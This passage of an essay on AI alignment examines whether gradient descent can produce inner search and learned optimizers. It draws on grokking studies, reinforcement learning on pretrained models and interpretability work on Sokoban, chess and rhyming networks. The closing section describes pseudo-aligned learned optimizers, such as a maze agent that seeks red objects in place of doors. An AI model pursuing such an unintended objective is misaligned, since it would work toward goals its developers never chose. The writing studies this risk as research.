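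The barrier also depends on assuming that the machinery is useless until complete. Diverting 200 bits from tuning takes 4 bits from each kind of task, or 1 bit for every 50 diverted. If each 50 bits of machinery improved the rules of thumb by at least 1 bit per task, the total would never fall. This is plausible for some parts of a search. A chess network could choose moves directly from a good estimate of who is winning, and a network that predicts the results of its actions can avoid obvious blunders without comparing whole plans. The part that compares candidates is less obviously useful on its own.

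### Two methods in one network

In the budget model, training has to give up some rules of thumb to build a search. A large network may have room for both. It could run them side by side and gradually rely more on the search.

Suppose the network's output is (1 − a)A + aB, where A is the output of the rules of thumb and B is the output of a search. Squared error and the usual log loss (applied to the network's raw scores) are both convex, which means that the loss of a mixture is never higher than the same mixture of the two losses:

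L(a) ≤ (1 − a)L_A + aL_B

If the rules of thumb have a loss of 1 and the search has a loss of 0.6, giving the search a tenth of the weight brings the loss down to 0.96 or lower. Raising the search's weight, a, from zero lowers the loss from the first step, and the loss never goes back above its starting value, so there is no barrier between two complete methods when the second is better.

But this only explains how a network could switch to a search it already has. One commenter on this idea objected that it describes pruning A + B down to B, not moving from A to B. The person who suggested the mixture agreed that two complete methods were unlikely to develop at the same time. The mathematics is also circular. The gradient for the weights inside B contains a factor of a, so a search with no influence on the output receives no training. A search with a small influence receives a little training,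 and it improves only if the unfinished version already lowers the loss.

### From memorizing to a general rule

The best-studied case of one algorithm replacing another is delayed generalization, or "grokking". Researchers train a small network on part of a table of modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock (modulo 113, 100 + 50 is 37). The network soon answers every training problem correctly but fails on the rest of the table. If training continues long enough, it learns the rest too.

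Pope (2022), in *Hypothesis*, suggested that gradient descent favors general circuits, which would explain why it changes a network that already gets every training answer right. A circuit is a part of a network that carries out one computation, and in this account a circuit is more general if it produces correct answers for more of the training examples. In Pope's simplest case, the network has two examples to memorize. It can store them in two separate circuits, or in a single circuit that recognizes either input and gives the right output for it. Only one example reinforces each separate circuit, and training on everything else tends to erode it. Both examples reinforce the combined circuit, so it recovers from this erosion more easily.

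On this hypothesis, a general rule emerges through many small mergers. For example, when a network learns to multiply modulo 97, a circuit that just multiplies is right whenever the product is below 97, which is about 7% of the multiplication table. Another circuit can subtract 97 from products between 97 and 193, and so on, until the circuits merge into one that computes how many times to subtract 97. Each stage is useful, so the general rule doesn't have to appear all at once. Pope thought the hypothesis was probably true but had not tested it.

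Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, had proposed a different explanation of grokking. In his account, memorizing is complicated, so the network might give the right answers a probability of only 0.95, for a loss of about 0.05. A general rule could reach 0.99, for a loss of 0.01. The network changes more or less at random until it reaches the rule, and then the probability it gives the right answers rises quickly. In the comments on Pope's essay, Shah agreed that most networks probably combine shallow circuits into more general ones, but he thought grokking was a special case in which no intermediate step between memorizing and the true rule is useful.

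The difference matters for inner search because Shah's account of grokking relies on luck to find the general solution, while Pope's describes a path to it. Shah's account suggested that a higher learning rate would speed up generalization once it had begun, since the remaining gradients were tiny. Commenters found that this worked for modular addition in one setup but never for a harder task with permutations, and Shah accepted this as a point against his account. Pope also noted that, in one published run, accuracy on unseen problems took about three-quarters of all the training steps to rise, which is slow for a lucky discovery.

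Another commenter doubted that circuits can always merge gradually. Defenders of the hypothesis had argued that a network with many weights almost always has some direction that strengthens a general circuit without raising the loss. The commenter replied that a one-megabyte memory chip has millions of connections, and changing any one of them makes the chip worse. Adding a row of cells and removing a column might improve it, but that requires many changes at once. The example shows that having many weights doesn't guarantee a downhill direction. If 20 directions each had an independent 50% chance of leading downhill, the network would be stuck only about once in a million times, but training makes the weights depend on one another, so the chances aren't independent. However, the chip is a finished design with nothing to spare, while a large network usually has weights that do very little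 and could become part of a new circuit.

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2023) largely answered the question for modular addition. Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm a small network had learned, which turns each number into an angle, adds the angles with trigonometric identities and reads off the answer. They could then measure how much of the algorithm was present at each stage of training. It formed gradually while the network was still failing on unseen problems. Accuracy jumped only later, as weight decay removed the memorized answers, so the change looked sudden from the accuracy curve alone.

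Varma and colleagues (2023) explained why networks end up using the general circuit even though they learn it more slowly. Weight decay favors whichever circuit can produce equally confident answers with smaller weights, and a memorizing circuit needs more weight for every example it stores, while a general one does not. If memorizing took 1 unit of squared weight per example and the general rule took 1,000 units in total, the general rule would use less for a training set of 5,000 examples, but memorizing would use less for 500. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted that a network that had already generalized would go back to memorizing if its training continued on a small enough dataset, and their experiments confirmed it. As we would expect from as-if selection, the circuit these networks learned first didn't determine which one they ended up using.

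Later work extends this picture to larger models. In *Shared Gradient Discovery and Superposition*, Mircea, Sadrtdinov and colleagues propose that language models generalize because different examples push the weights in a shared direction, and so toward a shared solution. This is close to Pope's idea, and they report that it helps explain how circuits emerge. Odonnat, Bouaziz and Cabannes (2025) made a network learn more efficiently by using knowledge of its circuits to order its training data, which would not have helped if only the final scores mattered.

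*The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* argues that training is less likely to find general algorithms. Once a network has a strategy that works reasonably well, refining it is usually an easier way to lower the loss than replacing it, even if the replacement would be simpler. The essay therefore predicts that training will produce combinations of shallow circuits. Furman, by contrast, treats grokking as evidence that deep learning searches for simple programs. The modular-addition results are compatible with both views, because researchers kept training those networks long after they had fitted the data, with strong weight decay and on a task that has one short, exact rule. A network trained to play chess or run a business has no such rule to find, and its developers may stop training it much earlier.

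### Selection among the parts of a network

The competition between circuits is a kind of selection, because several candidates exist at once and the gradient increases the influence of some and reduces that of others. The parts of a network therefore form a pool of candidates, though the objection that gradient descent has no such pool is correct for whole networks.

To see how this selection works, suppose a circuit passes through two layers with weight u in each, so its influence on the output is a = u². If the loss falls by g for each unit of extra influence, gradient descent in very small steps makes a grow at the rate 4ga. The circuit's influence therefore grows in proportion to its current size, like an animal population that breeds at a steady rate.

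A circuit's starting influence therefore matters a great deal, and a circuit that starts with none stays at zero. Suppose two circuits begin with influences of 0.01 and 0.001. For both to reach 1 at the same time, the weaker one must be 1.5 times as useful throughout. If it is only 1.4 times as useful, the stronger circuit reaches 1 first and may by then have removed most of the error that the weaker one could have corrected.

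This selection can find a much better algorithm without comparing complete networks, but it can only choose among circuits that are already present in some form. The search reading requires a choice among all algorithms. An inner search could be selected if the network had a weak version of one that helped on many training examples. Its generality would then be an advantage, since each of those examples would strengthen it. But if the search were useless until complete, there would be no useful partial version for training to strengthen.

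### Starting from a pretrained model

The discussion so far has assumed that training starts from random weights. Developers now usually apply reinforcement learning to a language model already trained to predict a vast amount of text, so the path to an inner search starts from that model instead. Several recent studies measure how much reinforcement learning changes such a model.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. They trained a 3-billion-weight language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. When the two methods reached the same performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved the models' other abilities much better. The best predictor of how much a model forgot was its KL divergence from the original model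 on the new task, which measures how differently the two models assign probabilities. The size of the change in the weights was a much poorer predictor.

They attribute the difference to the source of the training data, since in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own answers. A variant trained on the model's own correct answers stayed about as close to the original model as reinforcement learning did, while a method that learned from other models' mistakes drifted about as far as fine-tuning did. They also prove that, under simplifying assumptions and with a reward of 0 or 1, policy gradients converge to the fully successful policy that diverges least from the starting one.

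For a single question, the closest such policy discards the wrong answers and keeps the right ones in their original proportions. Suppose a model compares several approaches in 20% of its attempts and succeeds in 40% of those, while in the other 80% it relies on a shortcut that works only 2.5% of the time. Then 8% of all attempts reach the right answer by comparing approaches, and 2% reach it by the shortcut. After ideal training, the model compares approaches in 80% of its attempts, up from 20%, and the change takes only log₂(1/0.1), or about 3.3, bits of selection. If the original model had never compared approaches, this process would have left it with the shortcut.

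### How much the weights change

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, appeared to show that reinforcement learning is extremely local. They compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that it had changed only about 5–30% of the weights, while supervised fine-tuning had changed 85% or more. When they repeated the reinforcement learning but allowed only the same 5–30% of weights to change, they got nearly the same model. Runs with different random seeds shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with the 37% expected by chance.

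Later studies cast doubt on this. Most developers store weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which rounds away small changes. When Shenfeld and colleagues used 32-bit numbers instead, the model performed just as well, but the weights that had seemed fixed also changed. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of the weights receive a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99% are unchanged after rounding. A change must exceed roughly 1/256 of a weight's size to remain after rounding. For a weight of 0.01 and a typical step of 0.000003, reaching that threshold takes about 13 steps in the same direction.

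Rounding may be only part of the explanation. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the stored weights more carefully and found that between 36% and 92% stayed the same. They then compared five training runs from the same model, with different data and methods. In the layer they examined, the sets of changed weights overlapped by 55–60%, compared with 37–47% expected by chance. They conclude that the pretrained model steers updates towards particular regions, and that rounding makes this bias look like sparsity. When they rotated the weights without changing the model's outputs, the shared pattern disappeared. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) adopts their explanation and agrees that the full-precision change can be nearly dense.

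So there is better evidence that reinforcement learning makes small changes, in places that depend on the starting model, than that it leaves most weights alone. But a small change in the weights can still change the algorithm a lot. In the mixture of A and B, changing the single number *a* could switch the network from rules of thumb to search. And changing every weight could leave the algorithm the same.

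### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

A more direct test is whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems it could not solve before. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was correct. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark when given tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts.

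For example, suppose the original model has a 2% chance per attempt of solving each of two problems, and training raises the first to 60% but lowers the second to 0.01%. With one attempt, the average success rate rises from 2% to 30%. With 256 attempts, the original model solves each problem more than 99% of the time, but the trained model almost never solves the second, so its average is about 51%.

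Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues took 25 of the hardest grade-school problems that the original model had solved and read the reasoning behind its correct answers. For 24 of the problems, they found at least one valid solution. They also found that the original models already gave fairly high probability to the trained models' reasoning. By contrast, training on a stronger model's answers did add new methods.

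This is good evidence that the training they studied mostly made models use their existing methods more often. It doesn't establish a general limit, because they tested publicly available models from 2025 or earlier. They also suggest that longer training and repeated interaction with an environment might do more. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues instead that reinforcement learning with a curriculum can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of the original model.

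The exploration argument suggests why a curriculum, meaning a planned sequence of training tasks, could make this difference. If a problem has three steps and the model gets each right 1% of the time, it solves the problem once in a million attempts. If easier problems first teach it to get each step right half the time, it succeeds once in eight attempts. The developer has then created a path of small improvements that the original tasks didn't provide. Turner's argument still holds for those tasks, but it doesn't show that an ability is out of reach under every sequence of tasks.

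*Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) examines how a model can gain the ability to backtrack efficiently from a wrong turn, which is particularly relevant to inner search. In the paper's theoretical setup, the supervised training examples leave out some of the states a reasoner can get into, so supervised training doesn't change the model's choices in those states. In reinforcement learning, the model reaches them in its own attempts and can learn what to do there. The setup is simplified, but the result shows how reinforcement learning could improve a search by letting the model practice the parts that written solutions omit.

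### If the starting model already imitates planning

A pretrained model can already imitate some of the planning in human writing. The argument from human modeling doesn't explain why the model would use this ability for its own tasks. Reinforcement learning provides a reason, because it strengthens whatever leads to more right answers.

In the budget model, this is as if pretraining had already supplied the fixed 200 bits. With 1,000 new bits available, the total for each kind of task is (1000 − x²)/50 + x, which starts at 20 and rises immediately, reaching 32.5 at x = 25. The local process that was stuck at zero now reaches the best value by taking the same kind of steps.

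Pretraining would still have to produce this machinery in small steps, but under more favorable conditions. A text predictor gets feedback on every word, regardless of what it would have written itself, so Turner's exploration argument doesn't apply. It is also rewarded for predicting fragments of a plan. Recognizing that a list of options will follow helps before the model can judge the options, and predicting which option the writer rejects helps before the model can form its own plan. These partial gains provide the intermediate rewards that the rifle lacks, though they don't guarantee that the parts will combine into a working search.

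For pretrained models, then, premise 4 is much easier to defend, at least for planning in written reasoning. But the defense relies on the local reading, because it depends on what the starting model can already do. A model trained on different text might still have to cross the barrier. The defense also covers only the kinds of planning that people have written down. A search unlike anything in the training text would be very unlikely to appear at first, and reinforcement learning would need intermediate tasks or extraordinary luck to find it.

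## Searches and optimizers found inside trained networks

Gradient descent trained every network discussed below, so a clear case of search inside any of them would show that its small local steps can produce search. Researchers look for such cases with interpretability, the study of which computations a trained network performs. They often use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some fact, such as a future move, from the network's activations (the numbers it computes for a given input). A successful probe shows only that the information is present. To test whether the network uses it, researchers change the activations and check whether the network's behavior changes as predicted.

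The 2019 definition of an optimizer requires a search and an explicitly represented objective. We can check a network for both by asking whether it evaluates several candidates, whether it represents an objective separately from those candidates, and whether someone could change the objective so that the network searched just as well for something else. The third test is the hardest to pass, because a network may compare candidates by a rule too entangled with the rest of the network to replace.

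### Plans in a Sokoban network

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues designed the DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), a network for such games. The version that later researchers studied has three layers with memory and runs through all of them three times before each move. Each layer has 32 channels, which are grids of numbers laid out like the board.

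Training is model-free, meaning nobody gives the network a planning procedure or a model of what its actions do. In the usual setup, it receives a reward of 1 for each box it puts on a target and 10 for finishing the level, and it loses 0.1 per step. The trained network behaves as if it plans. For example, it solves 4.7% more levels if it has to wait six steps before its first move.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a DRC for 250 million steps and looked for its plan. They probed each square for the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe read only the 32 numbers that one layer held for that square. These probes did far better than probes given the board instead, and the predicted directions usually joined up into routes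 from boxes to targets. When the network had extra time, the predictions matched its later moves more closely.

Bush and colleagues then wrote different plans into the network. They used 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along one. They altered the activations so that the probes would read "never" along the short route and an arrow at the start of the long one. When they altered the final layer, the network solved the level by the long route 98.8% of the time in the agent levels and 80.6% in the box levels. Random changes of similar size succeeded 27.8% and 4.1% of the time.

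Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, reported similar results on standard hard levels. Their probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Changing a box's planned direction changed the agent's action to match in 49% of cases. The success rate rose to 82% when they counted an attempt as successful if any of the three other directions worked without getting the box stuck.

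They also found that the agent sometimes walks in a circle early in a level, although every step reduces its reward. The agent's plan improves about 60% faster during these circles than at comparable moments, and letting it wait for six free steps removes about three-quarters of the early circles. Training apparently taught the network to gain time for computation, which is hard to explain if it only applies fixed rules of thumb.

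### How the plan forms and changes

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues worked out much of the mechanism from the network's weights. They found that 59 of its 96 channels hold plans. For instance, a strong activation in a "down" channel means that a box on that square will move down. Erasing what the 59 plan channels carried over from earlier steps lowered the solve rate by 57.6%. Erasing the same information from the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing it from a random 37 of the plan channels lowered it by 41.3%.

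The network starts a plan from both the boxes and the targets. Some weights activate a few squares leading away from each box, and others activate squares leading towards each target. Small filters then copy each activation to the next square in the same direction, so paths grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Weaker filters add turns, which is why a path tends to go straight until something blocks it. The route is complete when two paths meet.

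Walls produce negative activations, which the same filters carry back along the path. These cancel the path's last few steps and let another branch grow. In one level, the researchers made the activations at a wall positive, and the network planned a route through the wall.

When two routes are equally good, such as down then right or right then down, both appear in the network at first. The "down" and "right" channels suppress each other at the box's square, so whichever is slightly stronger soon eliminates the other. After the researchers removed the connections between these channels, both routes stayed active.

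In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that this was not search. They defined search as generating several whole or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. They couldn't find a value for each plan inside the network, and waiting time didn't help most on the levels where A* explores the most. In the 2025 paper, several of the same researchers claim that the network is a mesa-optimizer and that the strength of a path's activation acts as its value.

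I think the later work shows fairly clearly that the network evaluates several candidates. It represents competing routes at the same time, drops those that run into walls, and selects among the rest. The evidence for a separate objective is weaker, because the same activation both represents a route and serves as its score.

That score also leaves out part of the reward. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, so a shorter route is better. But when the researchers started the network with two partial paths, each two squares short of complete, it chose the one that would be 13 squares long over the one that would be 7. The network usually picks short routes because they connect first, and the researchers found no sign that a path's activation reflects its length.

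These experiments changed the network's plans but not its objective. Researchers could test directly whether the objective can be replaced by altering the early weights so that backward paths start from some other object, then checking whether the agent pushes boxes there. This might work, because the filters extend a path in the same way regardless of what started it. But success would show only that researchers can change where the boxes should go. The network might be unable to represent any other kind of objective.

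### When the Sokoban search appeared in training

The 2025 study also saved copies of the network during training, which bears on whether small steps can reach a search. The researchers measured how strongly each direction's channels reinforced themselves and how strongly they suppressed the others. Their summary measure is

(self − cross)/(|self| + |cross|)

where "self" is the average weight from a direction to itself and "cross" is the average weight from one direction to another. It rose from about −1 to +1 by 19 million steps, less than 1% of the training.

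The competition between routes may have appeared less suddenly than this suggests, because the measure equals +1 whenever self is positive and cross is negative, however small they are. Weights of 0.001 and −0.001 give the same value as 0.5 and −0.2, which are roughly the values at the end of training. The competition could therefore have started very weak and grown over the remaining 99% of training, which would fit the account in which gradient descent strengthens a partial circuit that already helps a little.

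The result doesn't seem to depend much on the random seed. The researchers trained four more networks separately and found the same kinds of plan channels and extension filters in them, and the same competition between directions in most of them. But all five networks had the same architecture, and the researchers designed their automatic search for these parts around what they had found in the first network.

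Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) measured how much the network gained from extra waiting time as training went on. Most of the gain emerged within the first 70 million steps. On hard levels it kept growing until about 200 million steps and then held steady, but on medium levels it slowly shrank. They speculate that the network had learned better rules of thumb for when to think. If so, the result fits the budget model, in which extra training eventually goes into tuning, better than Hubinger's view that longer training selects more strongly for search. But the gain from waiting doesn't directly measure how much the network searches, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

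### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is the strongest chess engine that relies on a neural network. It normally combines the network with a hand-coded tree search, but *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network alone. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights that chooses a move in a single pass. Without the tree search, it still has a Lichess rating above 2600.

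The researchers selected about 22,500 chess puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version didn't, each with one best line of play. In each line, the player makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. For each puzzle, they made a slightly different position in which the best move was no longer as good. The network keeps a separate set of activations for each square, so they could copy the activations for one square at a time from the altered position into the original.

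In the tenth layer, copying the activations for the square where the third move would end lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. (The log odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p/(1 − p).) The largest effect from any unrelated square averaged 0.55. A probe could also identify the third move with 92% accuracy, whereas a probe on an untrained copy of the network identified the move's destination 15% of the time.

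Jenner and colleagues then found a route by which the information travels. In one part of the twelfth layer, a single number controls how much information passes from the third move's destination to the first move's. Setting this number to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than setting the other 4,095 numbers in that part to zero.

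This is strong evidence that Leela looks ahead, but Jenner and colleagues note that they tested only one line of play. They didn't test whether the network compares several lines, which is what they would call search. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reported that the network considers more than one line. On 609 puzzles with two promising lines, disrupting the squares of one line often made the network choose the other. Cruz also found effects from the fifth and seventh moves, although the probe's accuracy for the seventh was low.

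However, the opponent's moves had no significant direct effect in Cruz's tests when they ended on squares not shared with other moves. A tree search for chess has to consider how the opponent will reply. Probes found some information about these replies, so the network may use it in a way the tests missed. Or the replies may have been too obvious to matter. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, a 2026 study of Leela's networks, describes pathways that carry information between squares about attacks and the opponent's defenses. Such pathways could serve either look-ahead or rules of thumb.

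Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, showed that looking ahead doesn't always determine the move. They read out the move Leela would play if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 hard puzzles, some intermediate layer had the right answer, but the last layers replaced it with a wrong move. The right answer was often a sacrifice, and the replacement was safer. When they repeated Jenner and colleagues' three main tests on these puzzles, they found much the same look-ahead, with somewhat smaller effects.

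When they adjusted the network's activations near the end to put less weight on the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. The look-ahead had mostly finished by that point, so the adjustment changed how much its result counted against a general preference for caution, rather than giving the look-ahead a different objective.

Leela also has a separate output that estimates the probability of winning. In 97% of the puzzles it lost in this way, this output rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move Leela chose. The network can therefore evaluate positions, but it doesn't reliably choose its moves by that evaluation. We shouldn't expect it to do so exactly, because scoring each resulting position would take another pass through the network. The chess evidence strongly supports look-ahead, moderately supports comparison of several lines, and barely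 supports a separate objective that controls the choice.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming poems and found representations of possible final words for a line before the model had begun the line. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) counts this as some evidence for a limited form of trying out alternatives before acting.

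Researchers have since looked for the same kind of planning in models with public weights. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) uses couplets, such as one whose lines end in "fright" and "night", and distinguishes between a model holding information about a coming rhyme and using it. If a probe can read the rhyme much better from the activations at one position than from those elsewhere, that position holds information compatible with a plan. To show that the model uses this information, researchers must replace those activations with ones from a run that was heading for a different rhyme, and the output must change to that rhyme.

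It also matters whether the intended rhyme affects the words before it, so *What's the plan?* (2026) requires evidence of two stages. In forward planning, the model represents the word it is aiming for, and in backward planning it uses that representation to choose the words that lead there. A simple example of backward planning is writing "an" rather than "a" because the planned answer starts with a vowel. The study reports evidence of such planning in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion weights, and similarities with the findings on Haiku.

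*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) finds weaker evidence for the second stage in the Qwen-3 models. Changing the rhyme representation at the end of the first line made the larger models produce the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This is a fairly large effect, since the 14-billion-weight model found a correct rhyme only 60% of the time without interference. The researchers then kept the words the model had written with the representation changed, and had it finish the line without the change. It returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, though this figure is somewhat inflated because they used only examples the model had originally rhymed correctly. The words in between had apparently done little to prepare for the new ending.

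Rhyming differs from Sokoban because researchers can change the model's aim quite easily but have found little sign of a search that serves it. A model that holds several possible rhymes may pick the most probable one without working out what line each would require. Steering later words towards a word it has already picked would be closer to control than to selection in Demski's sense. The intended word is an objective in the 2019 sense only if the model uses it to score other possibilities.

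### Gradient descent inside a transformer

Some networks seem to contain a different kind of optimizer. If a prompt gives several examples of an unfamiliar task, a transformer can often do the next one correctly without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (von Oswald et al., 2022) proposes that the transformer does this by running gradient descent on the examples as it processes them.

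One layer is enough for one step. Suppose the prompt contains n examples, each with an input x_i and an answer y_i, followed by a new input x_q. We want a list of weights w such that w·x_i is close to y_i. A suitable loss is

L(w) = (1/2n) Σ (w·x_i − y_i)²

If w starts at zero, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

w = (η/n) Σ y_i x_i

so the prediction for the new input is

w·x_q = (η/n) Σ y_i (x_i·x_q)

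An attention layer, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions, can compute exactly this. It gives each example a key k_i and a value v_i, and gives the new input a query q. In the simplified version known as linear attention, its output is

Σ v_i (k_i·q)

If the keys and the query copy the inputs (k_i = x_i and q = x_q) and each value is the answer multiplied by η/n, the two sums are equal.

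For example, suppose the inputs 1, 2 and 3 have the answers 2, 4 and 6, and the new input is 4. With η = 0.1, one layer predicts 3.73, when the right answer is 8. The layer can also subtract its predictions from the known answers, leaving errors of about 1.07, 2.13 and 3.2. A second layer does the same with these errors, which amounts to another step of gradient descent. The prediction for the new input rises to 5.72 after two layers and 7.99 after ten.

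The construction shows only that suitable weights exist, but von Oswald and colleagues also compared it with trained transformers and reported that training finds it. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), they extended the idea to networks that predict the next item in a sequence. They hypothesize that the network fits a small temporary model to the sequence so far, improves this model by gradient steps and uses it to make the prediction. They call this mesa-optimization and stress that nobody built the fitting procedure into the architecture.

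Whether the label is right depends on how we read Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 definition. The label has some support, since the network adjusts temporary weights to reduce a particular loss, and Vendrov counts gradient descent as a central example of search. The 2025 Sokoban paper objects that fitting a regression isn't agentic behavior, which is true, but the definition requires only a search and a represented objective, not an agent.

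A stronger objection is that the layer computes a weighted sum that happens to equal a gradient step, without ever computing the loss or comparing candidates. The same objection applies to Gauss-Jordan elimination, which also finds the best answer by fixed arithmetic. The objection is more pressing on the local reading of training, which denies that gradient descent searches over algorithms because it only adjusts one network. Anyone who accepts that reading should also hesitate to call this an inner search, since the layer only adjusts one temporary model.

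The objective in the construction is partly replaceable. Reversing only the sign of the values makes the layer take a step that increases the errors. Replacing squared error with an unrelated objective would require different arithmetic, because the loss exists only in the form of the sum. So the construction is an optimizer in a mathematical sense, but it has no separate objective that another procedure could read and optimize.

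The survey *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) considered the evidence for this kind of mesa-optimization overwhelming on simple learning tasks, but found very little research on complicated ones. It also called for better ways to distinguish mesa-optimization from other forms of in-context learning. The results on simple tasks are therefore weak evidence about what a large language model does with an ordinary prompt.

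### What training had to add

All these networks had some help from their architecture or their task, so they don't show how far gradient descent would get without it.

| Case | Already in the architecture or task | Added by training |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Memory laid out like the board; repeated use of the same layers | Plan channels, path extension, backtracking and competition |
| Chess | A set of activations for each square; data on which squares a piece could reach; answers from a tree search | Links from later moves to the first |
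| Rhymes | Rhyming text written by people | Early representations of the final word |
| In-context regression | Layers that multiply examples together; a new function in each prompt | Weights that turn this into gradient steps |

Jenner and colleagues explain that Leela learned by supervised training from the results of a tree search that an earlier network had guided. The training data therefore gave Leela a good answer for every position, which already included much of the benefit of looking ahead. Leela still had to develop its own way of producing those answers in one pass, but this doesn't show that a network would learn to look ahead from wins and losses alone.

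Sokoban is better evidence because the network learned only from a reward and its own attempts. The repeated layers make it much easier to extend a path one square at a time, but Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a ResNet, a type of network that doesn't reuse its layers. Together with the confirmed interventions, this makes it hard to maintain that local training can never reach a search. But the search it reached is specialized for moving boxes on a grid, which falls well short of Wentworth's procedure that can accept almost any goal.

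A network may also represent its situation accurately without searching. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes Othello-GPT, a small transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Probes could recover the whole board from its activations, and when researchers edited that internal board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. A search needs such a representation, but a network can predict legal moves without comparing their outcomes.

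### Networks that don't learn to search

Good play doesn't prove that a model is searching, either. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) examined language models that had learned board play through reinforcement learning. On one three-by-three board of Xs and Os, a model misdescribed the pieces but still wrote out a plan that included its opponent's forced reply and chose an optimal move. On another, it said there were two Os and one empty square when there were one O and six empty squares, and again chose an optimal move. The study concludes that the models were probably responding to features of the prompt instead of searching over an accurate internal board. Even when written reasoning contains a search, the search may be shallow, as *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) found for the game four-in-a-row.

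Other networks solve a task without learning the short, exact algorithm that exists for it. Sandmann and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nikankin and colleagues, which found that networks can do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb. Vendrov expected the same outcome for search, and the finding counts against assuming that training always finds the most compact method.

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) studied the problem more directly by training small transformers to work out which points in a graph are connected by links, a task for which training data is practically unlimited. With the right mix of examples, the transformers learned to search from every point in parallel. Each layer enlarges the set of points recorded as reachable from each point. If A can reach B in four steps and B can reach C in four more, the next layer can record that A reaches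 C in eight. At this rate of doubling, six layers could cover up to 64 steps, so a fixed number of layers limits search less than it would if each layer advanced by one step.

But the transformers had trouble learning to search larger graphs, and neither adding more weights nor writing out the search step by step solved the problem. Hubinger and colleagues expected larger networks to be more likely to yield mesa-optimizers. In this case, the extra capacity didn't help training find a robust search, even though the task was only search and examples were plentiful.

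## Whether a learned optimizer would have its own objective

The Sokoban network compares routes, but it has no clearly separate objective that someone could replace. Premise 5 is about networks that do have one. If only behavior during training constrains the mesa-objective, a network could score perfectly in training while searching for something its programmers never intended.

### Objectives that tie in training

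Hubinger and colleagues' two equations nest one maximization inside another. Training chooses the weights that maximize the base objective, and the resulting network chooses the policy that maximizes its mesa-objective. If two mesa-objectives produce the same policy on all the training data, they score equally on the base objective, and neither equation determines which one the network will have.

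"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of an agent trained to navigate mazes where every door is red. The agent earns 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. In these mazes, an agent that looks for doors behaves exactly like one that looks for red things. In a maze with a blue door and a red object that isn't a door, the door-seeker still earns 1, but the red-seeker navigates just as skillfully to the red object and earns 0.

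Hubinger and colleagues call the door-seeker robustly aligned and the red-seeker pseudo-aligned. They use the term "inner alignment problem" for the task of making the mesa-objective match the base objective. Outer alignment is the separate problem of choosing a base objective that captures what the programmers want.

The programmers could break this tie with more varied mazes. If 1% of the training mazes had a blue door and a red object elsewhere, the red-seeker would average 0.99 and the door-seeker 1. On the search reading, any difference is enough to select the door-seeker, because the first equation returns whichever agent scores highest. On the local reading, those mazes only move the weights in the right direction, and the result depends on how strong their effect is and what the agent already does. On either reading, other objectives would still fit, such as looking for doors in mazes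 and for something else outside them.

Training data sometimes contains enough information to identify the right objective, but training doesn't use it. Suppose pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the reward depends on the lamp. An agent that maximizes light and one that maximizes button presses will both press the button as often as they can. The reward arrives when the lamp lights up, which shows that it comes from the lamp, but training evaluates the agents' behavior, which is the same for both.

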